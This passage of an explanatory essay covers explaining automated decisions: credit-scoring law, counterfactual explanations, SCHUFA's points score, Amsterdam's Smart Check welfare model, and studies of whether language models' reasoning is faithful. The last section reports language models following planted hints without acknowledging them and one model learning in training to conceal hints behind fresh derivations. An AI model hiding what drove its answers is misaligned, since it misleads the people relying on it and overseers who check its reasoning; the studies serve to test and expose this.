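CK knew that the operator had refused her and why. If an online shop stops offering a customer payment by invoice without telling them, they may know neither, and will find it much harder to meet this test. A German regional court's judgment, LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), makes it easier for the consumer. If a company pays an agency for scores, the court presumes that the score decisively influenced the company's decision unless someone shows otherwise. The CJEU may rule on automated scoring again, since *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reports a further request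 for a ruling.

### How software finds a counterfactual

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). They define such an explanation as the solution to an optimisation problem, a search for the input that gives the best value of some formula:

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

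In this formula, x is the person's real data, x′ is an altered version of it, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered version, and y′ is the output she needs. The squared term measures how far the model's output is from the one she needs. The last term, d(x, x′), measures how much the data has changed. The number λ sets the weight of the squared term, and the software raises it until the output is close enough to y′. The search therefore looks for the smallest change to her data that produces the output she needs.

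Suppose a phone company starts each customer at 400 points, adds 20 for every year at the current address and 5 for every €100 of monthly income, and accepts anyone with at least 550. A customer who has lived at her address for 2 years and earns €1,500 gets 400 + 40 + 75 = 515 points. She is 35 short, and would have passed with any of these changes:

- 1.75 more years at her address
- €700 more income a month
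- one more year and €300 more

Countless other combinations work too. To pick the "smallest" change, the company has to decide how many euros are equivalent to a year. Wachter and her co-authors recommend dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then adding the results. Which change is smallest then depends on whose data the company uses, as these invented figures show.

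| Typical variation among customers | Distance for 1.75 more years | Distance for €700 more | Explanation she receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years and €500 | 0.35 | 1.4 | Longer at the address |
| 1 year and €1,000 | 1.75 | 0.7 | Higher income |

The combined change of one year and €300 has a distance of 0.8 in the upper row and 1.3 in the lower row, so it is not the smallest change in either row, though it might be the easiest for her to make.

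### Choosing among true answers

All these answers are true of the scoring rule, and the data protection authority could confirm each one by rerunning the model with the changed data. But the company decides which of them the customer sees. If it mentions only income, she won't learn that her address counted. A single counterfactual therefore seems to fall short of the Court's requirement that she understand which of her data the company used, unless the company also lists that data.

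Some true answers are useless as advice. She can't change when she moved in, and waiting another 21 months won't get her a phone this month. If a model uses age, the software could advise someone to be ten years younger. Developers can prevent this by specifying which features the software may not change.

That is sensible if the customer wants to apply again, which Huang and Grote call recourse, but it can hide what she needs to contest the refusal. Suppose she has lived at her address for 4 years and the company recorded 2. With the right figure, she would have scored 555 and passed. The answer about her address can't tell her what to do next, but it points to the mistake. Similarly, learning that she would have passed as a man wouldn't help her reapply, but it would give her a strong reason to ask whether the company had discriminated against her.

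Advice that a person is able to follow can still fail, because one change in a person's life often causes another. Suppose the customer follows the advice about income and moves to another city for a job that pays €2,200 a month. Her years at the address fall to zero, and her new score is 400 + 0 + 110 = 510, 5 points lower than before. After moving, she would need €3,000 a month to qualify. The software treated income and years at the address as independent, and the explanation did not mention that changing one could affect the other.

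Counterfactuals also reveal less about the model than a formula does, which makes them attractive to a company with trade secrets. But a customer who learns that either 1.75 more years or €700 more would have been enough can still work out that one year counts as much as €400. If enough customers compared their letters, they could reconstruct the whole rule.

### What data protection experts thought of the explanations

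State and colleagues asked legal experts on the GDPR to judge several kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals. They contacted about thirty people, nine of whom completed a questionnaire. They also held six interviews of about half an hour each.

The participants had to imagine that they were the in-house legal consultant of a bank that decides automatically on credit. The model was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. The researchers trained it on loan records from southern Germany, and it classified 81.5% of the test cases correctly. Everyone saw a chart of SHAP values for the model as a whole, and two out of three explanations of an individual refusal:

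- a SHAP chart for that customer
- a table of counterfactuals from DiCE, a program that looks for several different ones at once
- a pair of rules from LORE, a program that gives one rule for why the customer failed and another for what would have led to acceptance

Each participant judged these for a customer the model had correctly classed as high-risk, and again for one it had wrongly classed as high-risk.

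Most of the experts found the explanations incomplete and hard to understand. The global chart did worst, partly because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. Opinions on the individual SHAP chart were mixed, and the experts were evenly split on whether the LORE rules would be clear to an average consumer. DiCE helped the experts understand the refusal, although most doubted that an average consumer would understand it. A small majority thought a customer could use DiCE to contest the decision, but the experts did not think it would show whether the decision was lawful and fair. One wrote that it "seems great to make a customer happy" but did not help to assess the risk of discrimination.

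These opinions hardly differed between the correct and the wrongful refusal. Several participants said they needed the same information about the model in either case. This raises the concern that wrongly refused customers may not notice the error from such an explanation, though the study did not test this.

Only four participants judged LORE and six judged DiCE, and State and colleagues do not claim that the results hold generally. The experts were also guessing what ordinary customers would understand. The reasons they gave are more useful than their judgments. For example, they complained that LORE did not make clear what would happen if the customer's other circumstances also changed.

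### Explanation cards

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) address that complaint in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. They propose that companies state with each explanation what the reader can and cannot conclude from it.

They describe a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year, has $4,000 in her account and is refused a loan. The bank advises her to increase her balance to $14,000. She raises her income to $55,000, saves $5,000 a year and plans to apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and earns more, and that having more than $14,000 would do no harm. She might also assume that the same advice would work for people with similar finances. With a complex model, any of these assumptions can be false. More savings or a higher income could even lead to another refusal, and she can't learn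 this from the counterfactual.

The proposal defines two kinds of stability mathematically. A counterfactual is stable if each feature has a range around its counterfactual value and the model accepts every combination of values within those ranges. It is stable around the input if people whose data is close to the applicant's are also refused and would all be accepted after the same change. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual gives reliable information about how the model behaves if and only if it has at least one of these properties.

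The phone company's advice to earn €700 more fails both tests. It takes the customer to exactly 550 points, so she would be refused again if she earned €10 less, and a neighbour who started with slightly less income would also fall short after the same raise. Searching for the smallest change generally has this weakness, because the search stops as soon as it finds an approval. A card for this customer could instead recommend an income of €2,300. It could add that €2,200 is enough if she stays at her address, but that she would need €3,000 right after a move.

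Günther and colleagues give an example card from a decision tree trained on German credit records. The card advises the applicant to open a savings account with at least 100 Deutschmarks. It states that this will work as long as she does not open a current account and keeps her savings above that amount. Her housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. The card also states that similar applicants under 26.5 years old are refused for the same reason and get the same advice.

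This is much more useful than the advice alone. It also shows that opening a current account could lead the model to reject a loan application, which few people would expect. An applicant might reasonably ask the bank to justify that.

A decision tree is an easy case because its branches divide applicants into regions with clear limits. For a more complex model, the stable region may be tiny, and the card would have to state this. The paper also contains a much more technical card for doctors who use SHAP. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings, and leave that to future work. Readers would still have to trust the company's calculations or rely on an authority to repeat them. The guarantees also apply only to the model the company analysed, so they may no longer hold if the company replaces that model before she applies again.

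### Article 86 of the AI Act

Günther and colleagues suggest that the cards could help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision about them and of the main elements of that decision. It covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way, and she considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

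Article 86 is wider than the GDPR right in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a person made based on a system's output. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer refuses an applicant after considering a score together with other documents, Article 86 may help the applicant where the GDPR does not. Article 86 applies only if other EU law does not already provide the right, so CK would probably still have to rely on the GDPR.

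Article 86 requires the explanation to come from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work and took the decision. In CK's case, the operator took the decision and Dun & Bradstreet ran the scoring. A company that only buys a score may not be the deployer of the system that produced it, and the operator might know little more about the calculation than its customer does.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, together with most of the Act. The 2026 amendment known as the Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15. Günther and colleagues report that these requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, but they give no new date for Article 86. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and postponing Articles 8 to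 15 does not in itself postpone it. Whether a refused applicant can already use it therefore depends on the exact wording of the amended Article 113, which sets the starting dates. The rights under the GDPR apply in the meantime.

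## Models simple enough to read: a German credit score and an Amsterdam welfare check

The explanation card for the German loan applicant came from a decision tree, which people can also read directly. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that decisions with serious consequences should rest on models that people can read this way. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she objects to the common practice of relying on explanations of black boxes produced after the fact.

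Her main reason is that such an explanation can't be completely faithful. If it agreed with the model on every case, a lender could use it in place of the model. An explanation that agrees on 90% of cases is wrong about one applicant in ten, and someone reading a single letter can't tell whether its explanation is wrong. An interpretable model avoids the problem because the reader sees the calculation that produced the result.

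Errors in the data are also easier to catch when people can repeat the calculation. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, takes in more than 130 items of information, and its formula is secret. Rudin points out that a typing error in one item can change the result without the defendant or the judge noticing.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

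The usual reply is that complex models predict better. Rudin calls this a myth for data that comes in tables with meaningful features, such as income or the number of missed payments. One of her examples is a list of rules that a computer derived from criminal records in Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years in any of these cases:

- he is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences
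- the person has more than three previous offences

The rules predict no arrest for everyone else. On the Florida records, they were about as accurate as COMPAS. A 19-year-old man with no criminal record can see that they class him as a likely offender purely because of his age and sex, so he knows exactly what to object to.

Rudin argues more generally that many different models usually fit a dataset almost equally well, and that a large collection of good models probably includes a simple one. She accepts that finding it can take a lot of computing and expert knowledge.

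The evidence from credit scoring is mixed. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit scores, ran a competition to explain black-box models of loan repayment. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead. Rudin and Radin (2019) report in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* that the best black boxes were less than 1% more accurate than this model. Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues (2015) compared 41 methods on eight credit data sets in *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring*, and several complex methods beat logistic regression, the industry standard. Logistic regression is only one kind of readable model, so this does not refute Rudin. But a lender with millions of loans may care about a small difference in accuracy.

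Replacing the two-feature loan model from the American case with a points table can reduce accuracy. If all four profiles count equally, the best table that simply adds points for each problem gives an applicant with only a missed payment a risk of 37.5%, compared with 30% in the model. A lender that accepts risks up to 30% would refuse these applicants if it used the table, but accept them if it used the model.

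Adding one line to the table solves this. The table now starts at 10% and adds 20 points for a missed payment, 10 for a short history and another 30 for having both, which matches the original model exactly. A person can still read it, but couldn't if it needed hundreds of such lines, so how much accuracy a readable table loses depends on how complicated the patterns in the data are.

### Trade secrets

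A company can also keep a simple formula secret. Rudin notes that a supplier can hardly charge much for three rules that fit on a card. She proposes banning black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version of the proposal would require suppliers to report how well the best interpretable alternative performs. One objection is that people will game a public formula. Rudin answers that a score they can raise without becoming more reliable probably measures the wrong things.

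SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, used logistic regression for its older scores. A statistician could have read the model if SCHUFA had not kept the weights secret. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA had to disclose the data it held about a person but not how it weighted that data, because the weighting was a trade secret. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre, could name some of the inputs, such as the number of current accounts, credit cards and phone contracts. SCHUFA's own description of the old scores listed types of data that "can be taken into account" but did not say how many points each was worth. SCHUFA later released a simulator to explain its scoring, but according to BASIC thinking's *Score-Simulator* (2022), the tool explained it only superficially.

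SCHUFA then became more open. Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that SCHUFA describes the change as voluntary, while commentators think the CJEU's rulings on credit scoring, including the one on Dun & Bradstreet, left it little choice.

### Adding up a SCHUFA score

On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a credit score that uses twelve criteria instead of about 250 data points. Scores range from 100 to 999, and higher is better. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score and says consumers can easily add up the points themselves.

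The table does this for an invented woman who rents her flat, has always paid her bills and moved eight months ago. Most of the values come from SCHUFA's descriptions of the individual criteria. Those for credit lines, new instalment loans and remaining loan terms come from Jäger's consumer guide, *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (2026).

| Criterion | Possible points | Her record | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
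| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 12 years | 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 6 years | 59 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 8 months | 6 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | No credit line | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for accounts and cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | One | 82 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | Two | 71 |
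| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0–66 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan | 61 |
| Instalment loan status | 0–19 | No loan | 9 |
| Mortgage or guarantee for one | 0–55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check reported | 0–38 | Yes | 38 |
| Total | 100–999 | | 741 |

According to Expatica, a website for people living abroad, a score of 709 to 775 is "good" and "outstanding" starts at 776. The woman is 35 points short of the top class.

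She can look for the reasons in the table. Her one application for a new current account took 35 points off her score, which would otherwise have been exactly 776. If she had lived at her address for ten years, SCHUFA would have given her 63 points instead of 6, for a total of 798. These are counterfactual explanations, and she worked them out herself, without relying on a company to choose which ones to tell her. She also doesn't need SHAP or a reference group to find out what a criterion contributed.

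Under the table, taking out a first credit card also lowers a person's score, which people might not expect. SCHUFA gives 24 points to someone with no credit card and none to someone whose first card is less than six months old. A person who takes out a first card therefore loses 24 points, plus 35 for the application if there was no other application in the past year. After a year the card earns 23 points, still one fewer than having no card.

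Outsiders can check some of SCHUFA's statements in the same way. SCHUFA says inquiries now make up around 20% of the score, compared with 40% in its old score for banks. The two criteria for inquiries are worth up to 216 of the 999 points, or 22%, so the new figure is about right. Outsiders can't check the old figure this way because SCHUFA never published the old points.

Even experts can get the criteria wrong. Huertas, who writes for the legal arm of the consultancy PwC, lists the consumer's age among the twelve. Age is not in the published criteria, and Jäger reports that SCHUFA says it does not use age, sex, origin or names.

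But the criteria still depend on age indirectly. A 22-year-old who could first borrow at 18 has a bank contract that is at most about four years old, for which SCHUFA gives 23 of 69 possible points. They also can't have had a credit card for five years, so they miss at least another 22 points. In total, they lose at least 68 points, even if they have never missed a payment. According to Jäger, SCHUFA replies that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a "good" or "outstanding" score. Whether the handicap is fair depends on how often young people with short histories actually fail to pay, which the points table doesn't show.

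### Accuracy and take-up

Rudin's claim would gain support if twelve criteria predicted defaults as well as 250 data points did. According to Huertas, SCHUFA says that the new score remains highly accurate and that tests by its corporate customers confirm this. But he warns that using fewer criteria may make the score less predictive, and advises firms to check whether they need more data or their own models.

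SCHUFA has said that 83% of consumers stay in the same score class under the new system, while 9% move up and 8% move down. These figures measure how similar the two scores are, but not which one better predicts who will default. That depends on whether the 17% who changed class fit their new class better than their old one. To find out, an independent researcher would have to calculate both scores for the same people and compare them with what those people later repaid. The customers who ran the tests have good reason to want an accurate score, which is some reassurance, but consumers have to rely on SCHUFA's own account of the results.

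SCHUFA reports that about 25% of the companies that bought its old industry scores have switched to the new score so far, including 8 of its 100 largest customers. It expects about half of all customers, and 25 of the 100 largest, to have switched by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get its approval before switching, so SCHUFA allows a transition period until the end of 2028.

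Until then, the woman with 741 points may apply for a loan at a bank that uses one of the old scores instead of the one she correctly calculated. In Jäger's guide, Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia criticises that it remains unclear which score a company uses in the meantime and how it is calculated.

Even a bank that has switched may refuse her for reasons of its own, so the points, which fully explain her score, only partly explain the refusal. Jäger notes that some banks apply their own criteria and also check income and spending.

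### Seeing how and accepting why

The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, collected complaints about the new score from local advice centres between March and May 2026. Its report, *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), describes striking individual cases but cautions that it does not indicate how common they are.

Some people could not see how their score had come about. One consumer's rating had fallen from "outstanding" to "acceptable", and he could not tell which factors were responsible. The published points explain his new total, but to explain the drop he would also need the points behind his old score. Another consumer asked SCHUFA for details and received only a general description of the method.

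One person wanted SCHUFA to correct its record of how long they had lived at their address. SCHUFA offered to do so only if they supplied an official certificate of registration, which costs money. The points table shows that a person loses 57 points if SCHUFA records eight months at an address instead of ten years. vzbv's *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* recommends that the law make credit agencies the main point of contact for such problems and require them to have enough capacity to deal with enquiries.

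Other people understood the criteria and objected to them. A man with more than €300,000 in cash and no debts had a score of 695, which is only "acceptable". His savings didn't count, because none of the twelve criteria covers them. Several consumers complained that they lost points for changing to a cheaper bank account. SCHUFA's *Can I improve my scores* recommends choosing financial products one can keep for a long time, and some of them suspected that this mainly benefits the banks.

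One consumer asked what his flat had to do with his finances. SCHUFA answers that people who have lived somewhere for only a short time run into payment difficulties more often. It explains the 55 points for a mortgage by saying that borrowers have passed a thorough check by a bank and usually have stable finances. Both reasons are plausible, but SCHUFA's descriptions give no default rates. A sceptic would want to know how much more often recent movers default than otherwise similar people who have stayed put. The 94 points for staying put look hard to defend if the difference is tiny, and even if it is large, some people will think it wrong to penalise someone for moving to take a job.

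vzbv says that a new section of Germany's data protection law will regulate scoring in more detail from November 2026. It asks how the law will prevent features unrelated to payment from putting people at an unfair disadvantage. A more detailed points table could not settle that.

### How an explainable boosting machine works

People chose SCHUFA's twelve criteria to be easy to add up. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a model with a similar structure, but a computer learns its details from data. Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and Johannes Gehrke laid the groundwork in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012), and Microsoft researchers later released the software under its present name.

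In its basic form, an EBM adds up one number for each feature:

log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a fixed starting value, x₁ is the person's value for the first feature, and f₁ is a curve that converts this value into a contribution. SCHUFA's points for time at an address form one such curve, rising in steps from 0 to 94. The log-odds are the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the outcome occurs divided by the probability that it does not. The software converts the log-odds into a probability at the end.

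The software learns the curves in small steps:

1. It starts with the same prediction for everyone.
2. It fits a very small decision tree that uses only the first feature to the remaining errors, and adds a small fraction of the result to the prediction.
3. It does the same with the second feature, then the third and so on, and returns to the first when it reaches the end.
4. After thousands of rounds, it adds together all the small trees for each feature, which gives one curve per feature.

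Because each step is so small, the order of the features hardly matters, and the model spreads the effect of a pattern across related features. The software can also add terms for selected pairs of features, like the extra line for having both a missed payment and a short history. It displays each pair as a coloured grid.

Suppose a city uses an EBM with three features to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The starting value is −1.0. For one applicant, the curves add 0.4 for her savings and 0.5 for the number of addresses she has had, and subtract 0.2 because she has received benefits before. The sum is −0.3, which corresponds to a 43% probability that an investigation would find a problem. If she had moved less often, the address curve could have subtracted 0.1 instead of adding 0.5, making the sum −0.9 and the probability 29%.

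Her moves therefore raised her risk by 14 percentage points. The same moves would add only about 8 points for someone whose other features already put him at 80%, because the contributions add up in log-odds, not percentages. A caseworker can still see which features raised a score and rank them, but SCHUFA's whole numbers are easier for a layperson to use.

The best-known success of such models is in medicine. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could decide whom to admit. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. These patients had in fact died less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment had saved many of them. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent them home. Doctors could see the asthma term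 in the model and remove it, but they might never have found the error in a neural network trained on the same data.

The doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how much a third address should raise suspicion about a welfare application.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam built a model of this kind, called Smart Check, to flag welfare applications for closer investigation for fraud or errors. The city wanted to investigate fewer people without cause and to treat applicants more fairly than caseworkers did. Dutch officials had reason to be careful because the national tax authority, using a discriminatory risk model, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

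*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025), in MIT Technology Review, documents what happened, as does *The Limits of Ethical AI* (2025) by Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit investigative newsroom. The city gave the reporters unusually wide access to the system and its test results.

Smart Check was an EBM with 15 features, including whether the applicant had received benefits before, the value of their assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality, age and postcodes, which can reveal a person's background. It trained the model on the results of about 3,400 past investigations. A flag sent the application to a caseworker for further investigation and did not itself lead to a refusal. Because the model was a sum, the software could list which features had raised the score of a flagged application.

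The city presented its plans to outsiders, including the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council came to oppose the system. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate whom the city consulted, also opposed it. He thought it was wrong to use data about past behaviour to predict what a citizen would do. His objection did not depend on the curves, so better curves would not have answered it. As with the SCHUFA complaints, a person can understand a criterion and still reject its use.

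### The bias tests and the pilot

The city tested whether Smart Check wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. As an invented example, suppose investigators find nothing wrong with 400 Dutch applicants and 100 applicants of other nationalities. If the model had flagged 80 of the Dutch applicants and 35 of the others, the rates of wrongful flags would be 20% and 35%. This standard calculation requires each person's nationality and the result of the investigation, neither of which appears in the model's curves.

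The first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than other applicants, even though nationality was not one of its features. Other features can correlate with migration background. For example, people who have recently arrived in a country may move more often, so the curve for the number of addresses would affect them more. A reader who knows the city might suspect this from the list of features, but can't tell from the curve how large the effect is or whether another feature offsets it.

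In response, the developers gave less weight in training to past cases in which investigators had found a problem with an applicant of non-Western background, and more weight to such cases among applicants of Western background. In tests on existing data, most of the difference disappeared. Both versions of the model were equally easy to read and could be distinguished only by testing their outcomes.

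In 2023 the city piloted Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The pilot also did not give the city convincing evidence that the model was better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

Chance may explain part of the reversal. The pilot covered 1,600 applications, but far fewer people were flagged, and fewer still in each group. If a group's true rate of wrongful flags is 30%, the rate measured in a sample of 100 people will usually fall between about 21% and 39%. A longer pilot would have given more precise figures, but it would also have exposed more applicants to a system that might be treating them unfairly.

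Lighthouse's own analysis also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, a bias the city's documents did not mention. This shows that outside reviewers can add a lot when they have a system's results as well as its design. It also shows that testing finds bias only in the groups that someone thinks to compare.

The city knew the outcome only for people it had investigated, and caseworkers had chosen most of those people because something looked suspicious. Neither the curves nor these tests could remove this weakness in the training data. If caseworkers had tended to overlook problems among one kind of applicant, the records would make that group look more honest than it was. Investigating a random sample of applications would correct this, but it would mean investigating people whom nobody has reason to suspect.

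Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for welfare in the city government, stopped the project in late 2023. The city had spent about €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who had worked on Smart Check for the city, told the reporters that Amsterdam could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate.

The decision was sensible on this evidence, but it did not make the old procedure fair. Caseworkers again choose which applications to investigate, and nobody can plot their reasoning as curves the way they could plot the model's. But the city can compare how often caseworkers wrongly investigate men and women, or Dutch and foreign applicants, using the same test that Smart Check failed.

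## Asking a language model why it gave an answer

Amsterdam's software could list the features that had raised an applicant's score. Suppose a bank instead gives a large language model (LLM) a loan applicant's whole file, including her payslips, bank statements and a letter about a recent change of job, and the LLM recommends refusing the loan. The loan officer has no points table to consult, but he can ask the model why, which he couldn't do with a scorecard. Within seconds, it will generate reasons in clear English that sound like an experienced colleague's.

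### Why feature-based methods suit language models badly

The bank could first try SHAP, treating every word in the file as a feature. But a file of 600 words has 2^600 combinations, a number with 181 digits, so the software can sample only a tiny fraction of them.

Words also depend on their neighbours much more than the columns of a table do. In "She has not missed a payment", deleting "not" reverses the meaning, and deleting "missed" leaves "She has not a payment". The resulting chart would partly measure how the LLM reacts to broken English. The software can delete whole sentences or documents instead, but the result is less detailed.

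An LLM's output is also harder to attribute to parts of the file. A credit model returns one number, but an LLM writes a recommendation of perhaps 200 words, each with its own probability given everything before it. The parts of the file that made "unfortunately" likely may not be the parts that made "unstable income" likely. Attribution works better if the bank makes the LLM answer only "approve" or "refuse", because there is then a single probability to divide among the parts of the file.

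Attribution also covers only one call to the model. Suppose the bank's system calls the LLM once to read the applicant's income from a payslip and again to assess the application, and the first call misreads €2,150 as €1,250. An attribution for the second call could correctly mark €1,250 as the main reason for the refusal, but it would not show the officer that the income had been misread.

### How researchers test a model's own account

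The officer will therefore probably rely on what the LLM writes about itself. This may be the reasons in the recommendation, the chain of thought that the LLM wrote beforehand, or its reply to a later question. The LLM produces all three by predicting text, which does not guarantee that they describe what caused the recommendation.

Researchers test such accounts by planting a cause of their own:

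1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. They ask the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, say C.
3. If the answer changes from A to C, they count the hint as having influenced the model.
4. In those cases only, they check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

If a hint changes 40 of 100 answers to the one it suggests, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, the rate is 25%.

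In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to difficult reasoning questions, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations did not mention them (recounted in Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*).

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested models trained to write long chains of thought. They used six kinds of hint with questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. Young reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a reader can't take length as a sign of honesty.

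### Results from newer models

Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Hints written as text changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and were not noticeably higher for larger models. Some of these answers may have changed by chance, because Young ran each question only once without a hint.

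The results depended heavily on the kind of hint and on who judged the reasoning.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, judged by Claude | Acknowledged, judged by keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
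| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For the middle column, another Claude model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The method in the last column accepted any telltale phrase, such as one about what the professor believes, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The two columns differ most for the professor hint. Nearly all the chains of thought seem to have mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. In the others, the model may have noted the opinion, written that it would work out the answer independently, and then given the professor's answer.

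DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the two tests, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. A percentage for the faithfulness of a model's reasoning therefore means little unless the reader knows which hints and judge produced it.

Many readers see only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), the same researcher searched for hint-related keywords separately in the reasoning and in the answer. Among 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted wrong answer, he found:

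- keywords in the reasoning but not in the answer in 55.4%
- keywords in both in 32.4%
- keywords in neither in 11.8%
- keywords in the answer only in 0.5%

For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, 93% of the chains of thought contained such keywords, but none of its 819 answers did. Keyword counts can include false matches. The word "source" counted as acknowledging the hint in the attached data, so a physics answer about a light source could have counted too, but such errors are unlikely to explain so large a difference. A loan officer who reads only the recommendation can easily miss an influence that the reasoning shows clearly.

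Even professional testers cannot always read a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's current flagship model, reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had no access to the chain of thought of the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo therefore had to use the older GPT-5.5 as the comparison when it measured how often Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested.

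### Hints that take work to follow

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that models are much less able to hide an influence when acting on it takes calculation. A simple hint states the wrong answer. A complex hint might instead give the formula (X + D) mod 4, where letters are numbered from A = 0 and "mod 4" means the remainder after dividing by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, or C. A model that can't work this out without writing down the steps has to reveal that it is using the hint.

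Emmons and colleagues tested only Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tried the idea on eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They used only questions that each model had answered correctly in at least half of its attempts without a hint. They measured how often a model followed a hint to a wrong answer without acknowledging the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer without the hint.

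For simple hints, the result ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was highest for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero for most models. Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but its reasoning disclosed this in nearly all of these cases. The experiment can't show whether the other models couldn't work out the complex hints or were less inclined to follow them once they had to reason openly.

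What counts as complex differs between models. Most of the eleven needed written reasoning to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Opus 4.8 hardly did. Models usually wrote down their reasoning even when they didn't need to. This is encouraging, but Dhoot and colleagues caution that nothing forces models to do this and that further training could end the habit.

These results suggest that a model's written reasoning is more likely to reveal an elaborate plot than a prejudice. A fraud takes many steps, and a model will probably write some of them down. But if an LLM has learned to associate foreign-sounding names with unpaid debts, it can follow that association without any calculation, much as it would follow a simple hint. Its reasoning may therefore omit the influence that a refused applicant would most want to contest.

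Dhoot and colleagues also studied how concealment develops during training in OLMo-3, whose developers publish its intermediate versions. After training on example answers, the model followed a simple hint on 19% of questions and often described switching to the hinted answer. In one transcript, it calculated that the answer was C, noted that the attached data gave B, and chose B while expressing uncertainty about the reason. After the next stage, which trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, the model followed hints on 15% of questions but concealed the hint in 57% of those cases, up from 43%. It now tended to produce a new derivation that ended at the hinted answer and to present this as its own reasoning.

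This was a single model, so the same training may affect others differently. But the later explanations would look better to a loan officer than the earlier ones, which disclosed that the model was ignoring its own calculation.

### Whether leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful

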